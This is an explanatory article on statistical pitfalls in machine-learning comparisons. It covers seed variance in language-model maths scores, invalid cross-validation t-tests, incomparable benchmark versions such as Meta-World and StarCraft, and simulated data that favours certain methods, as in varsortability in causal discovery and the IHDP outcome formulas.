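Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model's score can change even without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, with different seeds, on sets of competition maths problems. Two of the sets had only 30 and 40 questions. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is surprisingly high, since independent answers to 30 questions should give a standard deviation of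 at most about 9 points. In the paper's later results, with ten seeds per model, ten related models had standard deviations of 3.3 points (equal to one question) to 7.7 points on the 30-question test.

Scores also varied with hardware and software. The same model's score on the 30-question test differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's at 26.6%. With three seeds per score, some of that drop could be chance.

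Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers. The starting model averaged 28.7% on the 30-question test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between attempts. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for their three models, but in the retest these models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Most of the gains from reinforcement learning were within the spread of the starting model's scores. The clearest exception was DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% and also improved on other tests.

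A gain within that spread could still be real, but a single attempt couldn't have established it. An average of ten attempts is about three times as precise. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when starting from models without earlier training in reasoning. All of these were small models from early 2025, so the results are useful as a lesson in comparison but don't indicate what current models can do.

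The seeds in that study changed the models' answers but not their training. As in Miller's example, averaging many answers to each question reduces this noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averages of 32 answers per question had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on a 30-question test, about what we would expect if single attempts at the test had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Averaging more answers doesn't measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again, so the two kinds of repetition should be reported separately. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports both, with three training seeds for its main comparison and three evaluation seeds for fixed models.

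### When the generator draws new problems

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated training variation from evaluation noise and from the random choice of problems. The simulator generates small grid maps, each with a ball that an agent must find and pick up. Reveron-Fonseca trained a neural network with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for both, and tested every trained network several times on the same 64 maps. The average success rate was 84.0% with memory and 58.9% without.

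Evaluation noise accounted for only a quarter of the seed-to-seed variation in the gap, so testing the same networks more times helped little. Detecting a true 5-point gap would take 43 pairs of training runs with one test per run, or 36 pairs with three tests per run. A 10-point gap would take 11 pairs and a 20-point gap 3. These figures apply to one task and two small networks.

The choice of measure also mattered. Reveron-Fonseca classified each run by whether the network had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold twice in a row. Retesting the 30 saved networks with memory under new random seeds changed the classification of 8. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquired the task would take 93 pairs.

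Testing both networks on the same maps removes the average difficulty of those maps from the comparison. The result still depends on which maps the simulator drew, because some may suit one network more than the other. Estimating the gap between the networks to within 5 points would take 21 pairs of training runs for these 64 maps, but 178 for maps in general. Testing on only 64 maps would not give the success rate of the network without memory on maps in general that precisely, however many times training was repeated.

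### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Researchers with a limited dataset often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten equal parts called folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. This gives ten scores for each method, and many researchers then apply an ordinary paired t-test to the ten differences in score. That test assumes the differences are independent, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is also in the other nine training sets.

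This overlap creates a positive correlation *r* between the differences, which distorts the t-test in two ways. The differences vary less than independent ones would, so their sample variance *s*² is on average (1 − *r*) times the true variance. Their average is also less precise than an average of independent differences. To correct for both, researchers have to multiply *s*² by 1/*J* + *r*/(1 − *r*), where *J* is the number of differences, rather than by 1/*J* as in the ordinary test.

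The folds can't show how large *r* is, because a small spread could mean either a small true variance or a high correlation. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed assuming that *r* equals the share of the data held out for testing. The corrected variance is then:

variance of the average difference = *s*² × (1/*J* + test size/training size)

With ten folds, the correction changes the factor in the variance from 1/10 to 1/10 + 1/9, which makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. Repeating the procedure 30 times with new random folds gives 300 differences, and the corrected standard error is then 5.9 times the ordinary one. The ordinary test counts the extra differences as independent evidence, although they all come from the same data.

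Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often the ordinary t-test finds a significant difference between equally accurate models. They made two copies of each sample drawn from four real datasets and independently scrambled the same fraction of labels in each copy, so that models trained on the two copies would be equally accurate on average. Across 420 scenarios, the test found a significant difference about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 rounds, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. If Nadeau and Bengio's assumption were exactly right, the rates would be about 15% and 74%, so their assumption explains most of the excess false positives.

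The corrected test helps but does not fully solve the problem. In the same simulations, its false-positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with repeated five-fold cross-validation and 44% with repeated ten-fold, although it stayed near 5% under a different simulation design. *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of classifiers built to be equally good. More folds and repetitions made a significant difference more likely, and the correction only partly prevented this.

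Zeng and colleagues propose another test, SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data into random halves and cross-validates within each half. The two halves share no examples, so researchers can estimate the variance and the correlation instead of assuming a value. SHARP kept the false positive rate near 5% in nearly all scenarios. However, it compares methods trained on at most half the data, and their ranking could change with more data.

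These errors are common in published work. Zeng and colleagues examined 210 studies from leading biomedical journals that clearly described a test based on cross-validation, and 97% used a test that ignores the dependence. Many of the studies' findings may still be correct, since a large enough difference would remain significant under a valid test.

### Fresh training sets and shared draws

Researchers with a simulator can draw a new training set of the intended size for each run instead of reusing data, and score every model on a large test set that none of them trained on. The training runs are then independent, so an ordinary t-test works if the test set is large enough for its own noise to be negligible. Independence is less certain with semi-synthetic data, because the supply of real inputs is limited and the training sets may overlap.

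In each run, both methods should receive the same training set. An unusually informative sample then tends to help both, and much of its effect cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. If the two methods' scores in the running example have a correlation of 0.6 across five shared training sets, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 2.1 points to 1.3, and the uncertainty in the 3.0-point gap shrinks from ±2.2 points to ±1.7.

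Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt, but their explanation exaggerates the benefit because it adds the two methods' standard deviations instead of their variances. With very few runs, pairing can slightly widen the interval, because five differences provide less information about the spread than ten separate scores. With five runs per method, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.3. With 20 runs, a correlation of 0.07 is enough.

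The benefit of pairing runs depends on what the two methods share. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, all runs used the same training maps, and the seed controlled the starting weights, the order of the maps and the random actions during training. Across seeds, the two networks' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the success rates were unrelated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and the number of runs Reveron-Fonseca calculated implies about 11.7. Sharing a seed therefore barely reduced the variation in the gap between these networks, which had different structures. Sharing newly drawn training data should help more, because both methods would learn from the same examples.

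Two programs given the same seed can still generate different training data. If one program uses random numbers to set its starting weights before it generates the training set, its data will differ from the other's. The simplest solution is to generate each training set once, with its own seed, save it, and train both methods on the saved copy.

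## Can a published score be compared with results on a modified dataset?

A published score can replace a new run of the baseline only if the new method is tested on the same data under the same rules. In the running example, the baseline scored 89.0% on the original dataset, while the new method scored 92.0% on a modified one. Larger test sets and more training runs would make both scores more precise, but they would still be scores on two different problems.

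### Changes that keep the dataset's name

Researchers often modify a dataset without renaming it. For example, IHDP, a semi-synthetic dataset about an infant health programme, circulates in several versions. Even a small modification can raise a score by 3 points when the method hasn't improved.

Label noise is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a model identifies the true class of 93.3% of examples, and the generator labels 10% of examples at random, choosing either of two classes with equal probability. The model then gets 0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 50% = 89.0% right. If the researchers lower the noise to 3%, the same model scores 92.0%, and training it on the cleaner labels may raise its accuracy further.

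Class balance affects overall accuracy when a model is more accurate on one class than the other. A model that is right on 95% of one class and 83% of the other scores 89.0% when the classes are equally common, but 92.0% when the first class makes up three quarters of the test set.

Researchers also filter out examples they consider faulty or ambiguous, which models tend to get wrong. The baseline in the running example got 178 of 200 examples right, or 89%. Dropping seven of the examples it got wrong would raise its score to 178 out of 193, or 92.2%.

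The number of training examples can matter far more. *PaCo* (2022), a paper on simulated robot arms, reports that a standard method trained separately on each of ten tasks succeeded 61.9% of the time after 2 million practice steps per task and about 95% of the time after 5 million. Extra training data can also help one method more than another. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023) compares a new method, MOORE, with a standard one that learns the same ten tasks together. MOORE led by 2.3 points after 1 million total steps and by 25.8 points after 20 million.

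Rescaling the inputs affects some methods much more than others. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each example the class of the most similar training examples. If one feature runs from 0 to 1,000 and the rest from 0 to 1, that feature dominates the measure of similarity, so putting all features on the same scale can change the classifier's accuracy a lot. Rescaling makes almost no difference to a decision tree, because it compares one feature at a time with a threshold.

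A new split puts different examples in the test set, which typically moves a score measured on 200 examples by a couple of points by chance. A new split can also make the problem easier or harder. If researchers split the frames of a simulated trajectory at random, the training set will contain near-copies of many test frames. Putting each whole trajectory in either the training set or the test set removes these copies and usually lowers accuracy.

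A new version of a simulator can change the physics or rules that produce the data, even if researchers keep every setting the same. In reinforcement learning, it can also change the reward, the number that the program receives after each action and is trained to maximise. The developers of the simulator Meta-World changed its reward, and a team that included some of the original developers later measured the effect.

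### The two sets of rewards in Meta-World

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a target position. Researchers usually train one neural network on ten of the tasks or on all fifty, and report its average success rate. Rewards guide the training, but success is judged separately, by whether the arm has completed the task. The developers could therefore replace the rewards, and change what networks learn, without changing the tasks or the measure listed in results tables.

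*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes both sets of rewards. For the first set (V1), the developers wrote one function for lifting an object over a wall and adapted it to the other tasks. This function leads the arm through a fixed sequence: move the gripper above the object, lower it, close it, lift the object clear of any wall, carry it above the goal and put it down. For some tasks, maximising this reward would never produce a high success rate.

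The second set (V2) has a mostly separate function for each task. Each function combines several conditions, such as the gripper being near the object. Each condition contributes a value from close to 0 (far from met) to 1 (met), and the function multiplies the combined result by 10. Rewards therefore range from about 0 to 10 on every task, whereas V1 rewards vary much more in size between tasks.

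The size of the rewards matters because these methods train a network to predict future rewards on all the tasks at once. If one task has much larger rewards than the others, errors on that task dominate the training, and the network may learn the others poorly. With V2 rewards, McLean and colleagues measured much smaller prediction errors, and every method they tested on several tasks at once had a higher success rate.

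The developers described the new rewards in an updated manuscript with the same title as the 2019 paper, so a later reference to "Meta-World" could mean either set of rewards. McLean and colleagues write that the benchmark has undergone "numerous undocumented changes" since its introduction. Some researchers did state which version they used. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) includes a one-sentence footnote identifying the version.

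### What happened when one team ran every method on both

McLean and colleagues wrote their own versions of several methods, took the hyperparameters from the original papers, and trained each method with ten seeds on each set of rewards. They tested every trained network 50 times per task, once for each goal position. They summarised the ten seeds with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, so one failed or unusually lucky run has little influence.

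Three of the methods share knowledge between tasks in different ways. Soft Modularization (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*) uses a second network to determine how to combine shared modules for each task. PaCo mixes shared sets of network weights in different proportions. MOORE combines several "expert" networks and forces their outputs to differ from one another. The table gives success rates in per cent.

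| Method | Rewards behind the published scores | Ten tasks: published | Rerun, V1 | Rerun, V2 | Fifty tasks: published | Rerun, V1 | Rerun, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

The published scores put MOORE 16.9 points ahead of Soft Modularization on ten tasks. When both methods trained on V2 rewards, MOORE was 1.7 points behind. Most of this change, 13.1 points, comes from Soft Modularization scoring higher with the new rewards. The other 5.5 points come from MOORE scoring lower in the rerun than in its own paper.

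The rerun doesn't show that Soft Modularization is the better method. Hendawy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.6 points across MOORE's training runs. If both methods vary that much, the difference between two ten-run averages has a margin of error of about 5 points. Random variation could therefore easily explain a gap of 1.7 points, but not one of 16.9.

On fifty tasks, MOORE's published lead of 11.9 points became a deficit of 0.5 in the rerun. This result is less certain because an appendix to the same paper gives MOORE's rerun score as 72.0% instead of 65.3%, which would put it about 6 points ahead. The main text describes the two methods as level, which agrees with the lower score.

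McLean and colleagues probably ran PaCo without its two techniques for stabilising training, which may be a simpler explanation for its drop from 85.4% to 73.6% on ten tasks. Their appendix compares the rerun with a published score of 71.6%, which is what *PaCo* reports for that version.

McLean and colleagues attribute all the published scores in their comparison to Hendawy and colleagues, but the 71.8% and 61.0% for Soft Modularization come from Yang and colleagues. Hendawy and colleagues list Soft Modularization at 63.0% on ten tasks and leave it out of their fifty-task comparison. They copied the 63.0% from *PaCo*, which had rerun the earlier methods on Meta-World V2 because those methods' published results came from V1, from tasks with fixed goals, or both.

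The lead that Hendawy and colleagues published was therefore 25.7 points. Both scores came from V2, so different rewards can't explain it. The 63.0% is doubtful because McLean and colleagues got 84.9% from the same method with V2 rewards. Differences in the two teams' code, settings or length of training could account for the 22-point gap. A fair comparison requires matching versions, but even then a copied score can be wrong by more than the claimed gain.

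### Versions of the StarCraft challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II. A separate learned program controls each unit in a small battle against the game's own AI, and the score is the percentage of battles won. Difficulty varies widely between maps. In the first published results, QMIX, one of the methods tested, won 97% of battles on one map, 70% on another and 1% on a third.

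The scores also depend on the version of the game. *HAVEN* (2021) ran all its experiments on version 4.6.2 because the benchmark's difficulty ratings were based on it, and describes that version as harder than 4.10. Some of its baseline scores differed from those in earlier papers, and it gives inconsistent game versions as a possible cause. *AIR* (2024) also warns that results from different versions "are not always comparable". These reports are weaker evidence than the Meta-World reruns, which measured the effect of the change directly.

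*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) also used the older version, but expected the methods to rank much the same on version 4.10. Even if they do, scores from one version can't be compared with scores from the other. Suppose method A wins 70% of battles on the harder version and method B wins 65%, and both win 10 points more on the easier one. A is better on both versions, but comparing B's 75% on the easier version with A's published 70% on the harder one would make B look better.

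The scoring rule can also differ. The 2019 win rates are the highest of several measurements taken near the end of training, so they tend to be higher than a single measurement at the end. *PaCo* avoids this by scoring every method after the same number of training steps rather than at that method's best point.

### Running both methods on both versions

The remedy is to run both methods on both versions of the data, in a two-by-two design. Suppose the researchers in the running example do this and get these average accuracies.

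| | Original data | Modified data | Effect of the modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.0% | 91.5% | +2.5 |
| New method | 90.5% | 92.0% | +1.5 |
| Advantage of the new method | +1.5 | +0.5 | |

The advertised 3.0 points compare the bottom-right score with the top-left one, so they mix a change of method with a change of data:

advertised gap (3.0) = effect of the modification on the baseline (2.5) + advantage on the modified data (0.5)

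The researchers could also change the method first, which gives an advantage of 1.5 points on the original data. Modifying the data then adds another 1.5 points to the new method's score. The two calculations divide the 3.0 points differently because the modification helps the baseline more than the new method. Since the new method's advantage depends on the dataset, the researchers should report both 1.5 points on the original data and 0.5 points on the modified data.

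With 10,000 shared test examples and 10% disagreement, each advantage has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, without counting variation between training runs. The 0.5-point advantage on the modified data could therefore be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues tested their method and several baselines on the original Meta-World tasks, which had fixed goals, and on a harder version they added, in which the goals vary. On ten tasks with fixed goals, their method scored 87.0% and the strongest baseline 85.0%, a difference of 2.0 points. With varying goals, the scores were 71.8% and 67.4%, a difference of 4.4 points. If they had compared their own score on fixed goals with the baseline's score on varying goals, the apparent advantage would have been 19.6 points.

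The reruns by McLean and colleagues contain a more extreme example. On ten tasks, MOORE was 10.0 points behind Soft Modularization with V1 rewards and 1.7 points behind with V2. But MOORE's score with V2 was 11.8 points higher than Soft Modularization's score with V1. A comparison across versions can therefore show a large lead for a method that is behind on both of them. (The V1 result may be unfair to MOORE, since its developers chose its hyperparameters for V2.)

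Authors sometimes deliberately compare results across versions and argue that their version is harder. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a 74.5% success rate on Meta-World for a method that sees only camera images, and compares it with the official results of methods that receive exact positions. A better score with less information can be convincing if that is the only difference. But different rewards or amounts of training could help the new method more than the missing information hurts it, and only rerunning the baselines under the new conditions would show by how much. In the running example, the researchers might have believed that their modification made the data harder until they saw the baseline score 2.5 points higher on the modified data.

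If the researchers want to claim an advantage only on the modified data, they need just the two scores in that column. The original column shows whether the advantage depends on the modification and lets them check their copy of the baseline.

### Reproducing the published score first

Before running the baseline on the modified data, researchers should run it on the original data and compare the result with the published score. If their copy averages 80% instead of the published 89%, either their code, settings or data differ from the earlier study's, or the published score was wrong. Until they find the cause, they can't interpret the baseline's score on the modified data, because the same problem may affect it.

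Yang and colleagues did this check for the strongest baseline on tasks with fixed goals. Their own versions reached 85.0% on ten tasks and 35.5% on fifty, close to the 88.0% and 35.9% reported in earlier work, so they could attribute the baseline's much lower score on varying goals to the change in goals. McLean and colleagues came within half a point of both published scores for Soft Modularization with V1 rewards, which makes their V2 score more believable. *PaCo*'s 63.0% would be easier to judge beside a run of the same code on V1. If that run had also fallen far short of 71.8%, the code or settings would be the likely cause.

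Attempts to reproduce published scores often fail. McLean and colleagues also reran PCGrad, a method that adjusts training when different tasks pull the network in conflicting directions. They got 70.5% on ten tasks, compared with the published 90%, and 45.8% on fifty tasks, compared with the published 70%. They think the original experiments probably used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists. If so, no new method can be fairly compared with the published 90%.

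*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations* (2021) reports a success rate of 61% over ten seeds for a standard baseline whose published score, from a single seed, was 88%. The same paper introduced a method called CARE. *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CARE's code and parameters and the same version of Meta-World, but couldn't match CARE's published results after averaging over 10 or 20 seeds. A failed reproduction shows that the published score is not a reliable estimate of what the baseline achieves when new researchers run it, though it doesn't show which team made a mistake or whether the first result was lucky.

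The more precisely the earlier team measured its score, the closer a rerun should come to it. If the published 89.0% came from one training run and 200 test examples, its margin of error is about 5 points, so a rerun average from 84% to 94% would be consistent with it. The check would then catch only large errors. If the earlier team released its trained model and test set, a stricter check is to score that model again. It should get 178 of the 200 examples right, and any other number usually means that the data or the scoring has changed.

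If the rerun score is close but not identical to the published one, the researchers should use the rerun score in the two-by-two table, so that all four scores come from the same code, hardware and scoring rule.

### When a benchmark needs repair

Some benchmarks have faults, and if benchmarks could never be changed, researchers would have to keep optimising for the wrong thing. The V1 rewards in Meta-World made some tasks nearly impossible to learn. The original StarCraft challenge had too little randomness, so a program could do well by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Developers were right to change both. Fixing a fault may also change the ranking of methods, which is useful if the old ranking depended on the fault.

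Fixing a benchmark without renaming it makes old and new scores easy to confuse. When developers added randomness to the StarCraft challenge by varying the teams and starting positions between battles, they avoided this problem by naming the new version SMACv2. McLean and colleagues released a version of Meta-World that offers the old and new rewards as labelled options, so researchers can reproduce old results and use the better rewards for new work. They also argue that researchers should run their own baselines instead of copying published scores.

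Running every method again takes computing time, but often less than people expect. McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours on a single graphics processor for a training run on ten Meta-World tasks, and 25 hours for one on fifty. A full two-by-two comparison with ten seeds requires 40 runs, which would take about 240 hours on ten tasks and 1,000 on fifty. The same comparison might take minutes with a small model and a dataset from *make_classification*.

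When researchers can't rerun an old method because its code is lost or it needs too much computing, they can still report its published score if they list it separately and state which version of the data it came from. They shouldn't subtract that score from their own and call the difference an improvement.

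## Can the simulated data favour the new method?

Testing both methods on the same data makes the comparison consistent, but the data may still suit one method better. This is a particular concern in the running example, because the people who modified the dataset also invented the new method.

Simulated data can favour a method in two ways. First, the generator may satisfy the assumptions on which the method relies. For example, a classifier that assumes normally distributed features will do well when researchers draw every feature from a normal distribution. Second, the generator may leave an unintended regularity in the data that only some methods use. With ten informative features and otherwise default settings, for example, the *make_classification* function gives the informative features, on average, about four times the variance of the uninformative ones. A method that concentrates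 on high-variance features would therefore have an advantage, but putting all the features on the same scale would remove it.

Neither kind of advantage comes from chance, so larger test sets and more training runs don't remove it.

### How simulated variables reveal their causal order

The best-documented case of an unintended regularity comes from causal discovery, the task of inferring from data which variables cause which. Researchers rarely know the causes in a real system well enough to check a method's answer, so they usually test methods on simulated data. A program generates a random directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It then calculates each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. The method receives only the resulting table of numbers and has to recover the arrows.

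Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this procedure tends to give away the order of the variables. Suppose A causes B, so that B = *w*A + noise. The noise is independent of A, so the two variances add:

Var(B) = *w*² × Var(A) + Var(noise)

If *w* is above 1 or below −1, B must have a larger variance than A. With a smaller weight, B can still have the larger variance if the noise adds enough. In longer chains the variance builds up. Take a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, with both weights equal to 1.5 and all noise variances equal to 1:

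Var(A) = 1

Var(B) = 2.25 × 1 + 1 = 3.25

Var(C) = 2.25 × 3.25 + 1 = 8.31

Sorting these variables from smallest to largest variance gives the correct causal order without any causal reasoning. A variable with several causes could have a small variance if their effects cancelled out, but this is unlikely when the program draws every weight independently.

In typical simulations, the weights range in size from 0.5 to 2, so two thirds of them are larger than 1. The noise often has a standard deviation drawn from the same range. When it does, and A has no causes of its own, B has the larger variance more than 93% of the time.

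In real data, the order of the variances need not match the causal order, because variance depends on the unit of measurement. If A is a length, recording it in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and moves it to the end of the variance order, although its causes and effects haven't changed. The two orders may not match even when the variables share a unit. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player, whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

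To measure how well the variances indicate the causal order, they defined varsortability as the fraction of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with a smaller variance to one with a larger variance, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and chance would produce 0.5. The chain above has three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C), and the variance increases along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. If a change of units raised the variance of A to 5, the variance would decrease from A to B and varsortability would fall to 2/3.

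Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations, which used settings common in the field, and above 0.71 in several kinds of nonlinear simulation.

### A trivial method that matched the leading algorithms

A high varsortability doesn't prove that any algorithm benefits from it. To find out how much an algorithm could gain, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then predicts each one from all those before it, using a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient becomes an arrow.

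Two leading algorithms, NOTEARS (2018) and GOLEM (2020), start from an empty graph and adjust all the weights together to improve the fit. Both had recovered graphs very close to the truth on simulated data. On graphs of 50 variables with 1,000 observations, sortnregress did about as well as either.

The researchers then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This reduces varsortability to exactly 0.5. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable became far less accurate, and sortnregress did no better than the same regression with the variables in random order. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved but still didn't recover the true graph.

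A calculation with two variables shows why NOTEARS depends so much on scale. The algorithm looks for the graph with the smallest total squared prediction error across all variables. Take A and B from the chain above. If the arrow runs from A to B, nothing predicts A, so its full variance of 1 remains, and the noise in B adds another 1, for a total of 2. If the arrow runs from B to A, the total is 3.25 for B plus 0.31 for the part of A that B can't predict, or 3.56. The correct arrow therefore has a much smaller error. After standardisation, both directions give a total of 1.31, so the error no longer favours either. How scale affects training on large graphs is less certain, and Reisach and colleagues call their own account of it a conjecture.

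A defender of these algorithms could reply that standardising is unfair, because the scale of the data can carry real causal information. A 2014 theorem shows that the graph can be recovered from linear data with normally distributed noise if every variable has the same noise variance. Minimising the total squared error amounts to assuming equal noise variances, and standardising generally breaks that assumption. We would therefore expect the algorithms to do worse on standardised data.

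This is a good defence of the results on data with equal noise. But the algorithms had also done well on normally distributed data with unequal noise, where the theorem doesn't apply, and sortnregress matched them there too. Without information from the variables' scale, such data can at best narrow the answer to a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Reisach and colleagues therefore also graded the algorithms on whether they found the right set, and standardising still made NOTEARS and the equal-noise version of GOLEM much worse. The algorithms may still be useful to people who know that their variables are on the right scale, but few people with real data know this.

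The one real dataset in the study fits this interpretation. It has 853 measurements of a network of 11 signalling molecules in cells, and biologists largely agree on the network's causal graph. The dataset's varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and most of the algorithms did about as well as a random ordering or a graph with no arrows.

### Standardising does not remove every clue

Standardised data can still reveal the causal order. In the chain from A to C, the correlation between A and B is 0.83 and the correlation between B and C is 0.94. The noise has the same variance at each step while the signal grows, so neighbouring variables are more strongly correlated further along the chain. Standardising the data doesn't remove this pattern, because rescaling a variable doesn't change its correlations.

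Reisach and colleagues turned this into a rule that guesses a chain's direction by choosing the one in which correlations tend to rise. Both directions imply the same conditional independences, so a method that relies only on those could do no better than guess at random. With weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, the rule was right for 73% of standardised chains of three variables, 87% of chains of five and 97% of chains of ten. With weights between 0.1 and 0.9, it was right only 56% to 57% of the time. The range of weights may look like a minor technical setting, but it can determine how hard the problem is.

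Nonlinear simulations had a similar weakness. The researchers sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each one to all those after it. This order produced 60% to 91% fewer errors about the effects of interventions than a random order, depending on the type of graph. They did not test whether the published nonlinear methods exploit the same pattern.

### The IHDP data and the methods they favour

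In causal discovery, the regularity went unnoticed for years. The formulas that generated the outcomes in the IHDP dataset were public, but few papers discussed which methods those formulas would suit.

The Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) was a randomised trial that offered childcare and home visits to premature babies with low birth weight. Researchers use its data to test methods that estimate how much a treatment would help each individual. That effect is the difference between a child's outcomes with and without the treatment, and nobody can observe both. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill therefore kept 25 real features for each of 747 children and simulated both outcomes. She also left out the treated children with non-white mothers, so that the 139 remaining treated children would differ systematically from the 608 untreated ones, as they might without randomisation.

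In the version that machine-learning researchers use most, the average outcomes follow two formulas:

without treatment: exp(*s*)

with treatment: *s* + constant

Here *s* is a weighted sum of the child's features, plus a fixed offset. The program draws new weights for each simulated dataset and sets the constant so that the average effect on the treated children is 4.

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why TARNet beats causal forest by a wide margin on these data. (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect for people with given features.) TARNet is a neural network that predicts outcomes with and without treatment and subtracts one from the other, while causal forest combines many decision trees and estimates the effect directly. Comparing only these two methods can't show whether the type of model or the estimation strategy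 matters, so Curth and van der Schaar tested networks and forests with both strategies.

They expected the formulas to favour TARNet on both counts. A direct method has an advantage when the effect is simpler than the outcomes, because it doesn't have to learn the complicated parts that both outcomes share. In IHDP the effect is *s* + constant − exp(*s*), which is no simpler than the outcomes, so the direct method gains nothing. The exponential is also hard for trees, which predict by averaging similar training examples. The untreated outcome rises by about 5 when *s* goes from 1 to 2, but by about 94 when *s* goes from 4 to 5. For the few children with the highest values of *s*, an average over their neighbours is therefore far too low. TARNet also benefits because it learns one internal summary of the features for both outcomes, and both formulas depend on the same *s*.

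The results on 100 simulated datasets agreed with this reasoning. Indirect methods did best, and networks beat forests. Curth and van der Schaar then made one change, adding exp(*s*) to the outcome with treatment. The exponential cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other, leaving an effect of *s* + constant. This reversed almost every conclusion about the ranking. Causal forest performed best throughout, direct methods beat indirect ones, and networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests. The children and their features were the same in both experiments, so the change in formula must have caused the reversal.

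The usual way of averaging the results also helps TARNet. Across the 100 datasets, the standard deviation of the effect among children ranges from 0.04, where the effect is nearly the same for every child, to 51.51. Errors are largest where the effects vary most, so a few extreme datasets dominate the average. The forests had smaller errors than the networks on the datasets where the effects vary little.

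Curth and van der Schaar found the opposite bias in a second benchmark, from the 2016 ACIC competition. It has 4,802 real records with 58 features each, and 77 settings for simulating the outcomes. They tested three settings, all with exponentials in their formulas, yet this time the forests beat the networks. They traced this to the organisers' program, which converts 27 count features into yes-or-no values before calculating the outcomes. Decision trees can easily learn such a conversion because they work with thresholds. When the researchers gave both types of method the converted features, the networks improved substantially and the forests performed the same as before.

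The mix of settings in that benchmark also matters, because an average over all 77 will tend to favour indirect methods. Direct methods performed better when the treatment had the same effect on everyone, and indirect methods generally performed better when the effect varied a lot. The effect doesn't vary in 2 of the settings, has low variation in 32 and has high variation in 43.

These experiments used standard settings for every method, so better tuning might have changed some of the rankings. But the lack of tuning is unlikely to explain why a ranking reversed when one formula changed, because both experiments used the same methods and settings.

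IHDP remained a standard benchmark. Lacombe and Sebag (2025), in *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling*, discuss its faults and confirm that the datasets with the most variable effects account for much of their own method's total error, but they still use it as one of their two benchmarks. They take their baseline scores from earlier papers because some of the code isn't public and some of the settings are missing.

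### Several datasets called IHDP

A copied IHDP score can also come from a different version of the data. Hill described more than one set of outcome formulas and called the one with the exponential setting B. Vowels, Akbari and colleagues (2022), in *A Free Lunch with Influence Functions?*, point out that the software package for generating the data calls the same formulas setting A. "Setting A" in a paper could therefore refer to either version, unless the paper states whose labels it uses. Vowels and colleagues write that the outcome with treatment is the exponential one, whereas in the other two papers' formulas it is the outcome without treatment. Because of the evidence that IHDP favours certain methods, Vowels and colleagues included it only for completeness and gave its results less weight.

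Researchers also use two collections of simulated outcomes, one with 100 datasets and one with 1,000. *Reducing Selection Bias in Counterfactual Reasoning for Individual Treatment Effects Estimation* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2019) compares a new method with published scores on both. One baseline, a variant of TARNet called CFRW, has an error of 0.88 on the smaller collection and 0.76 on the larger, so a new method with an error of 0.80 on both would beat it only on the smaller one. The paper's own method had errors of 0.67 and 0.68, which gave it a lead over CFRW of 0.21 on the smaller collection and 0.08 on the larger. Tuning may explain some of the difference between the two CFRW scores, since the 0.88 comes from a later paper by another team, which chose the settings by its own procedure.

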